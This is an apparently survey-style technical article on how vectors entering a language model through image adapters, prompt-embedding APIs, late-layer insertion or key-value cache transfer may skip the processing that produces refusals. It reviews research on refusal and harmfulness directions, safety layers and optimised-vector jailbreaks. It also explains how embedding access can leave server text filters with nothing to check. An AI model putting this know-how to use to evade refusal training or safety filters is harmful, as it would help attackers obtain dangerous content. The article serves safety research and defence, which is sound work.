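# Continuous input channels that bypass a language model's early processing, and what they do to its safety behaviour

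## How vectors reach a language model without passing through its vocabulary

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a document. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as a request for help with building a weapon. Text enters the network through a fixed list of words and word fragments, called the vocabulary. Images, sounds and the internal states of other models have no entries in that list, so engineers convert them into vectors, which are lists of real numbers, and feed those in directly. A continuous input channel is any route that lets in such vectors without picking them from the vocabulary. By 2026 these channels are common, and anyone who attaches a photograph to a chat is using one. But models learned to refuse mostly from text. Whether they still refuse when a request arrives as vectors depends on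 what happens to those vectors inside the network, which depends partly on where they enter.

### The ordinary path of text

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The model looks up each number in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of *d* numbers for every vocabulary entry. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, *d* is 3,840. The lookup produces one vector for each position in the input.

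The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in Gemma 4 12B. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position take in information from other positions, in most language models only from earlier ones. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to what is already there. In lightly condensed notation from Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, with $X^l$ for the vectors after layer $l$:

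$$X_{SA} = X^{l} + SA(LN_1(X^{l})), \qquad X^{l+1} = X_{SA} + FFN(LN_2(X_{SA}))$$

SA is attention, FFN is the feed-forward network, and the two LN terms rescale the vectors. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, but some layers later its hidden state differs between a river bank and a savings bank, because attention has mixed in information from the neighbouring words.

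After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every vocabulary entry, picks a token, appends it and repeats. When an answer begins in a chat, the final position holds the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The first word of the answer, including the start of any refusal, therefore comes from the hidden state at that position. The model stores the keys and values that attention needs from earlier positions, for every layer, in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

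A language model's layers can process any vector of the right length, and they don't check whether it is a row of the embedding matrix. vLLM is an open-source program that serves language models, and its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* points out that looking up vectors in this matrix is only the traditional route.

### Soft tokens at the input

The most common continuous channel puts vectors, called soft tokens, where word embeddings would go. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for images. A vision encoder, a network that its developers trained separately on pictures, turns an image into a sequence of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_T$. An adapter maps each vector to the width of the language model, $p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$, and these visual tokens join the text embeddings $e_j$ in a single sequence, $[p_1, \dots, p_T, e_1, \dots, e_n]$. The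 adapter can be small. In their controlled experiments, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues used a three-layer network and trained nothing else. Learned prompts and links also supply soft tokens. A learned prompt needs no encoder, because gradient descent sets its soft tokens directly. A link is a trained map that turns one language model's hidden states into soft tokens for another.

In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), Harwath, Raj and colleagues call an encoder plus an adapter the dominant design for both images and audio, and say that Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni use it. Outsiders mostly have to infer the details of current closed commercial systems.

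Some 2026 models have dropped the encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12B model replaces a vision encoder of 550 million parameters with a single matrix multiplication of 35 million parameters, which turns each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a soft token. It also cuts audio into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 samples and projects them into the embedding space. These raw vectors still need encoding, and Harwath and colleagues found that the language model's own early layers do it, so images and sound do not skip those layers in this model. They gave Gemma 4 12B the same recordings with different accompanying text and pictures and compared the hidden states at the audio positions. The similarity stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 and then declined. The results for images were much the same.

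More designs may go in that direction. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained different designs from scratch on the same data with equal total compute. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, but models whose encoder was trained jointly with the language model did as well as those with a pretrained encoder. So did models with vision-only modules inside the language model's earliest layers. The Chinese model Kimi K3 already uses a jointly trained encoder.

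Serving software can also give callers direct access to the same entry point. vLLM has an option to accept prompt embeddings, which are vectors the caller has computed in advance. On one of its two interfaces, the caller must supply the entire prompt this way, including the system prompt and the markers for who is speaking. The documentation warns operators to enable the option only for trusted users, citing the risk of a crash from vectors of the wrong shape. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* guide for its NIM server promotes the feature for privacy because the original text can stay on the client, but this also leaves a text filter on the server with nothing to check. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* covers the option for Amazon's AI chips and suggests a multimodal encoder as one source of the vectors. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo, another of its serving frameworks,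 the vectors bypass only the tokenizer and the embedding table, then go through the transformer like any others.

### Entry at later layers

Late insertion lets vectors skip a model's early layers. *DeepInsert* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran only the text through the first layers and added the image, audio or molecule vectors at a later layer. With LLaVA-1.5, an open vision model, insertion at layer 4 matched or beat the ordinary design on average, and insertion at layer 8 lowered average performance by about 1 percent. Most of these results come from models retrained for late insertion, but when Choraria and colleagues inserted the vectors at middle layers without retraining, the models still performed competently. The purpose was to save computation, and late insertion seems to have been used only in research.

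Some released models inject visual features at several layers. The idea goes back to *DeepStack* (2024), which fed different visual tokens into different layers by adding them to the residual stream. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of its vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, on top of the usual soft tokens at the input (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*, IBM Research credits a similar scheme for much of Granite Vision 4.1's performance, and vLLM's code for Granite 4 Vision injects image features at eight layers. But Qwen3.5, from February 2026, went back to injecting visual features only at the input (Bazi, Al Rahhal and colleagues, *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing*, 2026).

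Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry point determines the model's answer. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, supplied the edited version either at the input or at the later entry points, and asked the model for the object's colour. The scores below are the net share of answers that changed to the new colour, minus the same figure for an unedited object.

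| Model | Later entries | Edit at the input only | Edit at the later entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Granite Vision 4.1-4B | 7 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Features that skip the first few layers can therefore determine the answer in one model and have no effect in another. A finding of no effect also depends on the test conditions. On synthetic images of striped shapes, later features with a conflicting stripe direction switched 20 percent of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers when the input image was sharp, and 81 percent when it was slightly blurred. These tests used colours and stripes, not harmful content. An ordinary user also cannot set the earlier and later features separately, since the model derives all of them from one file.

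Two other routes let vectors in without giving them a place in the input sequence. In cross-attention, extra layers allow text positions to draw on image vectors that never pass through the language model's own layers. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision (2024) used cross-attention, while newer open-weight models mostly use soft tokens. Transferring a key-value cache bypasses the most processing. One model processes the prompt, a trained map converts its cache into a second model's format, and the second model answers as if it had processed the prompt itself. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) demonstrates this for current open-weight architectures. It is still mainly a research technique, although *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) mentions a first hosted service.

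### Refusal training, jailbreaks and access

Developers teach refusal in roughly two steps. They first fine-tune the model on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Then they let the model produce its own answers and reward the better ones, which are refusals for harmful requests and help for harmless ones. Both steps adjust the same weights the model uses for everything else, rather than adding a separate filter, until certain patterns in the hidden states make a refusal the likely continuation. Baser and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, note that the decision to refuse depends on the model's internal representation of the prompt, and that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of the answer.

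Developers built many vision models by attaching an encoder to a finished chat model that had already been trained to refuse harmful requests. In their experiments, Krojer and colleagues trained the adapter only on image captions and kept the language model fixed, so no example of a refusal came through the image channel. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the adapter, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. They then trained all the parts together and applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the whole model. Refusal training is almost certainly nearly all text for simple adapter models. For the large commercial models this is an inference, because companies seldom publish how much of their safety data contains images or sound.

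A jailbreak is an input that makes a model fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under a given condition, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is often another language model, and rates from different judges are hard to compare.

An attacker's options depend heavily on access. Someone who can only upload a file chooses pixels or sound samples within the range the file format allows. The service may resize or compress the file, and its encoder and adapter then determine the resulting vectors. The uploader sees only the answers. Someone with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each input number to make a chosen answer more likely. They can also set the soft tokens directly on their own hardware. A server that accepts prompt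 embeddings gives an intermediate level of access. The caller chooses the vectors but does not control the machine, and if the served model has open weights, the caller can compute effective vectors on their own hardware.

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, so a white-box attack on its embeddings adds little danger there. Such attacks can help explain how refusal works. They become a practical threat if the results carry over to a service that accepts only files or one that accepts vectors.

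### Which positions skip what

Image vectors can skip a language model's early layers entirely, as when they enter at layer 8 and layers 1 to 7 never run on them. They can also skip early processing in effect. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input already resemble the hidden states of text in the middle layers, so the early layers still run on them but may add little. Shukor and Cord observed that in a language model with fixed weights, text vectors change drastically in the first layers, while image and audio vectors change much less throughout.

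Both kinds of skipping apply only to the inserted vectors. If a user uploads a picture of a bomb and types "How do I make this?", the typed words still pass through every layer, and so does the final position, where the answer begins. This is true even in the late-insertion design of Choraria and colleagues. But the final position may have no access, through attention, to what the early layers would have computed at the word "bomb" if the user had typed it.

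How much it matters that an image skips the early layers depends on when the model uses it. In LLaVA-7B, Choraria and colleagues measured how strongly the last text token attends to the visual tokens at each layer. They found that this attention occurs mostly in the intermediate layers, apart from a burst in the first two that their other tests suggest is dispensable. An image that enters at layer 8 may still influence the decision to refuse if that decision forms at the final position in the intermediate layers, but it arrives too late if the decision relies on earlier processing at the harmful words themselves. Cache transfer is the exception, because in the set-up of Baser and colleagues the answering model processes only the last token of the prompt before it starts to write.

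### Four explanations for a loss of refusal

If a model refuses a request in text but fulfils the same request when part of it arrives as vectors, at least four failures could explain the difference, and more than one may occur in the same model.

The *skipped computation* hypothesis is that the early layers do part of the safety work, for instance by combining separate words into a recognisably harmful whole, and that the incoming vectors miss this step. If so, refusal should weaken as the entry layer moves deeper, and sending the same content through the early layers should restore it. The effect would apply to ordinary harmful pictures as well as crafted ones. Models without an encoder offer a comparison, because their images pass through the early layers. The obvious objection is that the final position still goes through every layer.

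According to the *mismatch* account, every layer may run, but the safety layers, where hidden states for harmful and harmless requests begin to separate, respond only to patterns that text produces. Image vectors are often systematically offset from text vectors with the same meaning, which is called a modality gap. Shukor and Cord found that text and image vectors occupy separate narrow cones of directions inside the model, even though they activate largely the same weights. If mismatch is the cause, shifting the image vectors towards the text region should restore refusal without retraining. The difficulty is that the model can still describe the picture well, so the offset would have to disable the safety layers but leave comprehension intact.

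The *missing training* explanation is that the model never learned to refuse harmful inputs from this channel because its training included no examples of refusing them. If so, training on a modest number of harmful images paired with refusals should fix the problem without changing the architecture. That result alone would not rule out mismatch, because the new training might work by reducing the mismatch. Correcting the vectors without changing the weights would better distinguish the two explanations.

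*Search freedom* concerns deliberate attacks. A prompt of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ is one of $|V|^n$ possibilities, and gradient descent cannot move continuously between them. A run of $n$ soft tokens can be any point in a space of $n \times d$ dimensions, which gradient descent can search directly. In Gemma 4 12B, each soft token has 3,840 adjustable numbers. The search may reach vectors that no text produces and that refusal training never covered. On this account, unoptimised inputs should meet the usual refusals, and attacks should get harder when the attacker has to work through pixels and an encoder. A high success rate for optimised vectors is therefore weak evidence of skipped computation, since the search could succeed even if every layer ran on every position.

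## Whether adapter outputs resemble middle-layer states

Visual tokens usually pass through the language model's early layers, so they can avoid any safety processing there only if those layers have little effect on them. Three findings suggest that this is the case: visual tokens point in similar directions to middle-layer text states, they change little in the early layers, and some models perform as well when the tokens skip those layers.

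Any of these findings can hold without the others. A random vector would pass through the early layers almost unchanged if its norm were large enough, though it would resemble no text. A model may work with layers skipped because its developers retrained it to do so, even if the visual tokens did not arrive in a finished state. A token that resembles a middle-layer state may still lack a small component that later layers depend on.

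### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

Two older methods for learning what a visual token encodes compare it with isolated vocabulary entries. EmbeddingLens ranks the rows of the embedding matrix by their cosine similarity to the visual token, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. LogitLens applies the model's final step to an earlier hidden state and lists the words that state would make most likely as the next token. But a word's hidden state moves away from its embedding within a few layers, so a visual token could closely resemble a word in a sentence without matching any isolated entry.

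LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, uses words in context as the reference. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions of parts of photographs through each language model and stored hidden states of the words at eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. For a visual token with hidden state $h$, the score of word $t$ in description $j$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$s = \frac{h \cdot r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}}{\|h\| \, \|r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\|}$$

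where $r$ is the stored state of that word. The five highest-scoring words serve as the reading of the token. For a patch of a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in a description of a large tower with clocks.

OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged the readings. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words named something in the patch, something elsewhere in the picture or a related idea. The test is lenient, but an adapter trained for only 100 steps scored about 12 percent, a rough estimate of how often matches occur by chance. GPT-5's judgments matched Krojer and colleagues' annotations in 84 percent of 1,020 cases.

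The comparison covered 15 vision models. Nine were built by pairing each of three language models with each of three vision encoders and training only the adapter, and the other six were released models. Averaged over all models and the layers examined, LatentLens made 68 percent of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32 percent for EmbeddingLens and 24 percent for LogitLens. The LatentLens results varied widely among the released models, from 86 percent for Molmo-7B-D to only 33 to 35 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

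The resemblance depends on training the adapter on language. When the adapter learned only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of a picture, interpretability fell by 34 points, and the nearest words had no overlap with those from the caption-trained adapter. The encoder does not need to have seen text, since DINOv2, which learned from images alone, produced tokens about as readable as those of the other encoders. The adapter can also be simple. Replacing the three-layer network with a single matrix changed the score by 0.2 points. Soft tokens from a learned prompt or a link have other training objectives, so results for image adapters may not apply to them.

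### The layers that visual tokens resemble

Each stored text state has a layer number, so a visual token's nearest matches show which stage of text processing it resembles. In OLMo-7B with the SigLIP encoder, most matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8, rather than layer 1 as expected if adapters produced something like word embeddings. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, most came from layer 16, both at the input and after the tokens had passed through later layers. All six released models showed a similar jump. Krojer and colleagues call it the Mid-Layer Leap and report that it usually goes to about layers 8 to 16.

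That range is approximate. The index held no states between layers 4 and 8 or between layers 8 and 16, so when the best match was layer 8, the closest layer could be any from 5 to 15. The best match also varies by model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers trained the language model together with the encoder for part of training, tokens at the input matched layer 4.

The text state closest to a token may still not be very close to it. For Llama 3 and Qwen2 with the CLIP encoder, the best cosine similarities at layer 16 formed two clusters, at 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. Even at 0.4, the angle is 66 degrees, and only 16 percent of the token's squared length lies along its best match.

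This helps to reconcile LatentLens with the finding of Shukor and Cord that image and text vectors occupy separate cones. When they compared average image vectors with average text vectors between layers, the cosine was only about 0.1 in one set of models and 0.15 in another. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a visual token is a sum $h = a + b$, where $a$ is its text-like content and $b$ is an offset at right angles to every stored text state. Then

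$$\cos(h, r_j) = \frac{a \cdot r_j}{\|h\| \, \|r_j\|}$$

The offset appears only in $\|h\|$, which is the same for every candidate word, so it lowers all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A token can therefore be far from all text and still have sensible nearest words. Krojer and colleagues are sceptical of the separate cones. After many experiments, they concluded that published accounts of the effect were too simple.

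A refusal mechanism that responds to $a$ should work on images, but one that the offset disrupts might not, even though an observer could read the token's content in both cases. LatentLens cannot distinguish these possibilities, because Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the readings affect a model's behaviour.

Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) take a different view of the early layers in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, concluding that the language model gradually translates images into text. They trained a LLaVA-style model built on Qwen2.5-3B and compared its visual tokens with the vocabulary. At the input, the nearest word embeddings had cosines of only about 0.1 with the visual tokens and were mostly unrelated to the picture. At the output, the words often fitted, such as "tail" and "belly" for patches of a cat. The poor match at the input is not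 strong evidence for gradual translation, because a token that already resembled a middle-layer state would also be far from the word embeddings.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct sign that the early layers process visual tokens. Fan, Tong and colleagues made the same kind of comparison layer by layer, using a tool they call EmbedLens. They took visual tokens from inside the outlines of labelled objects and checked whether the object's name was among the five nearest word embeddings. The name was among them for about 2 percent of these tokens at the input and about 10 percent after layer 7. Most tokens never came close to the right word, but the early layers evidently moved some closer to it.

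Some visual tokens carry little content for the language model to develop. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fan and colleagues found that about 40 percent of visual tokens were nearly identical from one image to the next. Removing the largest group of these, about 30 percent of all visual tokens, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. These near-identical tokens may explain some of the low similarities that Krojer and colleagues saw with CLIP, the encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. The pattern did not appear in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL or InternVL3, so it seems limited to older encoders.

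### Why long vectors barely turn

Visual tokens usually have a much larger norm (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) than text vectors. Krojer and colleagues found that it was 10 to 100 times larger in many cases. The difference comes from larger values in all dimensions rather than from a few extreme ones.

Each part of a layer computes its update from a rescaled copy of the vector $x$, a design known as pre-norm. Rescaling removes the original length, so $\mathrm{LN}(cx) \approx \mathrm{LN}(x)$ for any $c > 0$. Multiplying $x$ by 20 therefore leaves the update almost the same, but the update now lands on a vector 20 times as long. If the update has length 1 and is at right angles to $x$, it turns the vector by

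$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{1}{\|x\|}\right)$$

An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has norm 1, and by about 3 degrees if it has norm 20. Four layers add eight updates, two each. If all eight have length 1 and are at right angles to the vector and to each other, the cosine between the result and the starting vector is $\|x\| / \sqrt{\|x\|^2 + 8}$, which is 0.33 for a norm of 1 and 0.99 for a norm of 20.

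Real updates vary in size and direction, but measurements show the same contrast. In the models where Krojer and colleagues trained only the adapter, a text token's similarity to its own starting vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while a visual token's often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

So visual tokens would change little whatever they contained, and their stability is not independent evidence that they arrive already processed. A small change in direction also doesn't prove that the early layers add nothing useful. An update of length 1 is about a twentieth the length of a vector of norm 20, but if the original vector has no component in that direction, a later layer with the right weights could still detect the update. The early layers could in principle add a small signal of harmfulness to an image position without noticeably changing the vector's direction.

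The extra length doesn't make an image more influential when other positions attend to it, either. Attention computes keys and values from the rescaled vectors, and Shukor and Cord observed that rescaling brings the norms of image and text vectors much closer together inside each layer.

To test whether the vector length of the visual tokens matters, Fan and colleagues multiplied the tokens by 0.01 before passing them to the language model. The tokens then changed in the early layers much as text does, and the model's image understanding got worse. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the adapter enlarges the vectors so that they bypass redundant early processing.

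Because of the rescaling, shrinking the visual tokens barely changes the input to the first attention step. But it makes their direction much easier to change later. When a vector's norm falls from 20 to 0.2, a single update of length 1 can turn it by 79 degrees. The loss of performance therefore shows only that a model trained with large-norm visual tokens needs their original direction to last, not that the early layers had nothing to contribute. A fairer test would train a model with small-norm visual tokens from the start.

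Qwen2-VL-7B is an exception to this stability. The similarity of its visual tokens to their starting vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the model's layers, although text still changed more. Its developers also trained the language model on images, which may have taught the layers to process them more actively. Early processing matters even more in models without an encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B.

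### When text positions draw on the image

Besides processing the image positions, the early layers might move information from the image to the text, and an image that entered at a later layer would miss that too. Several earlier studies concluded that this transfer happens mainly in the first layers, since they found that text positions attend strongly to visual tokens there and that blocking this attention lowers performance.

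*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. The attention weights at each position must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no information from other positions is needed. Tokens that collect this surplus are known as attention sinks. If early visual tokens are mainly sinks, the model should need some of them to be present, but it should not matter which.

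They tested this by blocking different sets of visual tokens in the early layers, mostly in LLaVA-1.5. With no tokens blocked, the 7B and 13B versions averaged 72.6 across four benchmarks. Blocking the tenth of the visual tokens that received the most attention in the first two layers made almost no difference, and blocking the other nine tenths lowered the average only to 71.5. The model also did about as well with either half of the tokens missing. But blocking all of them in layer 1 cut the average to 65.2.

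In a further test, Fan, Zhao and colleagues separated the two roles more cleanly by moving all the attention from text positions to the image onto one randomly chosen visual token. This kept the total attention the same but removed nearly all the content. The 7B model normally scores 61.95 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Blocking the image in the first two layers reduced the score to 57.41, but moving the attention onto a single token left it at 61.98. Moving the attention in the first seven layers gave 61.51.

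In the middle layers, by contrast, moving the attention onto one token reduced the GQA score to 49.42, worse than blocking the image outright. Blocking the most-attended tenth of the visual tokens in layers 9 to 15 reduced the score to 54.09, while blocking the least-attended tenth had no effect. So in LLaVA-1.5 the strong early attention carries little image content, and the text positions begin to use that content at about layer 9.

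Newer models seem to follow a similar pattern. In *PlaM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut off access to the visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards in five models, including two versions of Qwen3-VL. Scores were low when the models could attend to the image only in the early layers, rose quickly as access extended into the middle layers and then levelled off. Early access alone is therefore not enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is necessary, because the models always had it.

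### Models that skip the early layers

Skipping the early layers is the most direct test of whether visual tokens need them. Choraria and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with DeepInsert, their design for inserting visual tokens at a later layer. They moved the entry point in a finished model, and separately trained a version with the later entry point from the start of its image training. The POPE benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object appears in a picture, so guessing gives a score of about 50.

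| Entry point | POPE, no retraining | POPE, retrained | Average of eight benchmarks, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (ordinary design) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 58.2 |
| Layer 4 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 58.3 |
| Layer 8 | 77.9 | 84.8 | 56.9 |
| Layer 12 | 56.3 | 83.9 | 54.9 |
| Layer 16 | 47.8 | not tested | not tested |

Results from the retrained models support the idea that the first few layers are unnecessary for processing images. The 13B version showed the same pattern, averaging 60.5 both with the ordinary design and with images entering at layer 4, and 59.6 with images entering at layer 8.

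The column without retraining is evidence against the stronger claim that the adapter's outputs are already equivalent to hidden states from layers 8 to 16. If they were, the finished model should lose little when it receives them at those layers. Instead it lost 8 points at layer 8 and was close to guessing by layer 12. Part of the loss at layer 12 and beyond must come from the text positions, which would normally have begun to draw on the image by then. That explains less of the loss at layer 8, where either the small changes in the early layers or the missing attention sink in layer 1 seems to matter. The outputs could still resemble middle-layer states without being able to replace them.

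Audio input can also enter at a much later layer if the model is retrained for it. LTU, a model that answers questions about sounds, recognised everyday noises with 81.3 percent accuracy in its ordinary design. Without retraining, its accuracy was 81.7 percent when the sound entered at layer 4, but 32.4 percent when it entered at layer 16. After retraining, LTU could take in sound as late as layer 24 of 32 with little loss, averaging 50.1 over five classification tests, against 51.4 for the ordinary design. In a model for describing molecules, the input skipped half of the 24 layers without any loss. Choraria and colleagues suspect that the number of tokens explains the difference from images, because these two models compress their input into 32 soft tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576.

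In a similar experiment, Fan, Tong and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with image features entering at different layers and scored it on another set of benchmarks. Entry at layer 5 gave the best average, 53.3 against 52.7 for the ordinary model, while entry at layer 8 or 10 scored below the ordinary model. The gain at layer 5 came entirely from object-location tests, where the score rose from 54.0 to 56.8. Scores for general questions and for reading text fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the early layers blur spatial information. The result shows that vision does not need those layers, but it is weak evidence that skipping them improves vision in general.

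Image positions still need processing somewhere in the language model. Kim and colleagues trained models in which attention never updated the visual tokens, although text could still attend to them. With a 3B language model, the score on text and charts in images fell from 27.4 to 10.7. With a 7B model, it fell only from 31.8 to 27.6. Fan, Tong and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with either attention or the feed-forward network switched off at the image positions. General scores fell by less than a point, but the object-location score dropped from 54.0 to 50.6 in one case and to 37.2 in the other. These results are compatible with late entry, since a model that receives an image at layer 5 can still process it in all the later layers.

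After retraining, the later layers of the late-entry models, rather than the adapter, had apparently learned to do the skipped work. When Fan, Tong and colleagues looked for object names in these models, they found nearly the same share of readable tokens at the entry point as in the ordinary model. That share normally rises in the early layers, but here the rise was spread over the layers after the entry point. The later layers apparently learned to do this work because training on images rewarded them for it. Training on captions and questions about photographs gives no comparable reward for refusing harmful requests, so any safety work in the skipped layers might be lost.

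## Where in the network a harmful request is recognised and refused

An input can avoid refusal by skipping the early layers only if those layers help to produce the refusal. In most measurements on text, the network recognises harmful requests between about a quarter and three quarters of the way through its layers. But many of these measurements were taken at the last few positions of the prompt, just before the answer begins, rather than at the harmful words themselves. They are therefore only indirect evidence about vectors from an image or another model, which take the place of those words.

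### The refusal direction

A chat model's hidden states for harmful requests differ on average from those for harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other gives a vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it from 128 harmful requests, $H$, and 128 harmless ones, $B$:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

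Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the hidden state at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$ when the model processes request $t$. They used only the positions after the user's words, where markers close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Each combination of position and layer gives one candidate vector, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal while having little effect on harmless requests. That vector's direction is the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses refused and answered prompts instead of harmful and harmless ones. This ties the vector more closely to behaviour, since models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

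Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusal by intervening on it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction from the hidden states, the models answered harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

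The best vector came from quite different depths in different models, as this selection shows. The count of layers starts at 0.

| Model | Layer of the refusal direction | Layers in the model | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 | 80 | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 | 32 | 38% |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 | 32 | 44% |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 32 | 53% |
| Yi 6B | 20 | 32 | 63% |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 | 40 | 65% |
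| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 78% |

The vector controls refusal best at these layers, but the model does not necessarily compute refusal there. The vector at layer 12 of Llama-3 8B reflects what layers 0 to 11 have added, and later layers may add more. The search also excluded the last fifth of each network, where a vector could work simply by blocking the first word of a refusal.

The positions that supply the vector hold only template markers, so attention has to bring evidence of harm there from elsewhere in the prompt. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention) that contribute most to the refusal direction at the last position. These heads normally attend to the user's request. When the prompt ended in an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search to defeat refusal, they attended to the suffix instead, and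 activation along the refusal direction fell to about its level for harmless requests. The experiment covered only one small model and one suffix, but if refusal generally works this way, a harmful picture can trigger it only if such heads attend to the visual tokens and can use what those tokens contain.

A single direction does not fully account for refusal. With that direction removed, Llama-2 7B fulfilled 80 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 23 percent with its default one, according to a classifier from the HarmBench test suite. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those on safety grounds and those because the model lacks an ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly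 refusing harmless ones, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place. A model may therefore still refuse a request even when the reading on one refusal direction is low.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their vector encodes that a request is harmful or that the model is going to refuse. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025. They found that the same subtraction gives a different vector at the last token of the user's request than at the template markers that follow. The vector at the request's last token, called the harmfulness direction, tracks whether the model represents the content as harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues also showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak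 has suppressed the refusal.

Chua and colleagues compared the harmfulness and refusal directions in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The two were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. At layer 27, role-play jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Jailbreaks that used automated rewording did the reverse, and those that disguised requests as programming tasks suppressed both signals.

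A model could fail to refuse a harmful image in the same ways. If the image doesn't produce the harmfulness signal, a detector that reads that signal will miss it. If the image produces the signal but the model doesn't refuse, the detector could still work, and training might only need to strengthen the connection between the harmfulness and refusal signals.

The harmfulness direction may partly reflect how a request ends rather than whether it is harmful. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the request explained the readings along this direction in 71 of 75 training runs. If harmful and harmless examples tend to end in different kinds of token, for instance because only one set uses full stops, then the difference between the two sets' averages at that token will partly measure punctuation. Images would make the readings even harder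 to interpret, since the last token of the typed question may be unrelated to the picture.

### Finding the safety layers

Researchers can also look for the safety layers directly, without a refusal direction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, drew 500 random pairs of harmless requests and 500 pairs of one harmless and one malicious request. For each pair they compared the hidden states at the last token, layer by layer. If $\bar{c}_l^{\,NN}$ is the average cosine similarity after layer $l$ for the harmless pairs and $\bar{c}_l^{\,NM}$ the average for the mixed pairs, the gap is in essence

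$$\Delta_l = \arccos\left(\bar{c}_l^{\,NM}\right) - \arccos\left(\bar{c}_l^{\,NN}\right)$$

The harmless pairs serve as a baseline, because any two requests differ in content. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was close to zero in the earliest layers, widened sharply from the middle layers and then levelled off.

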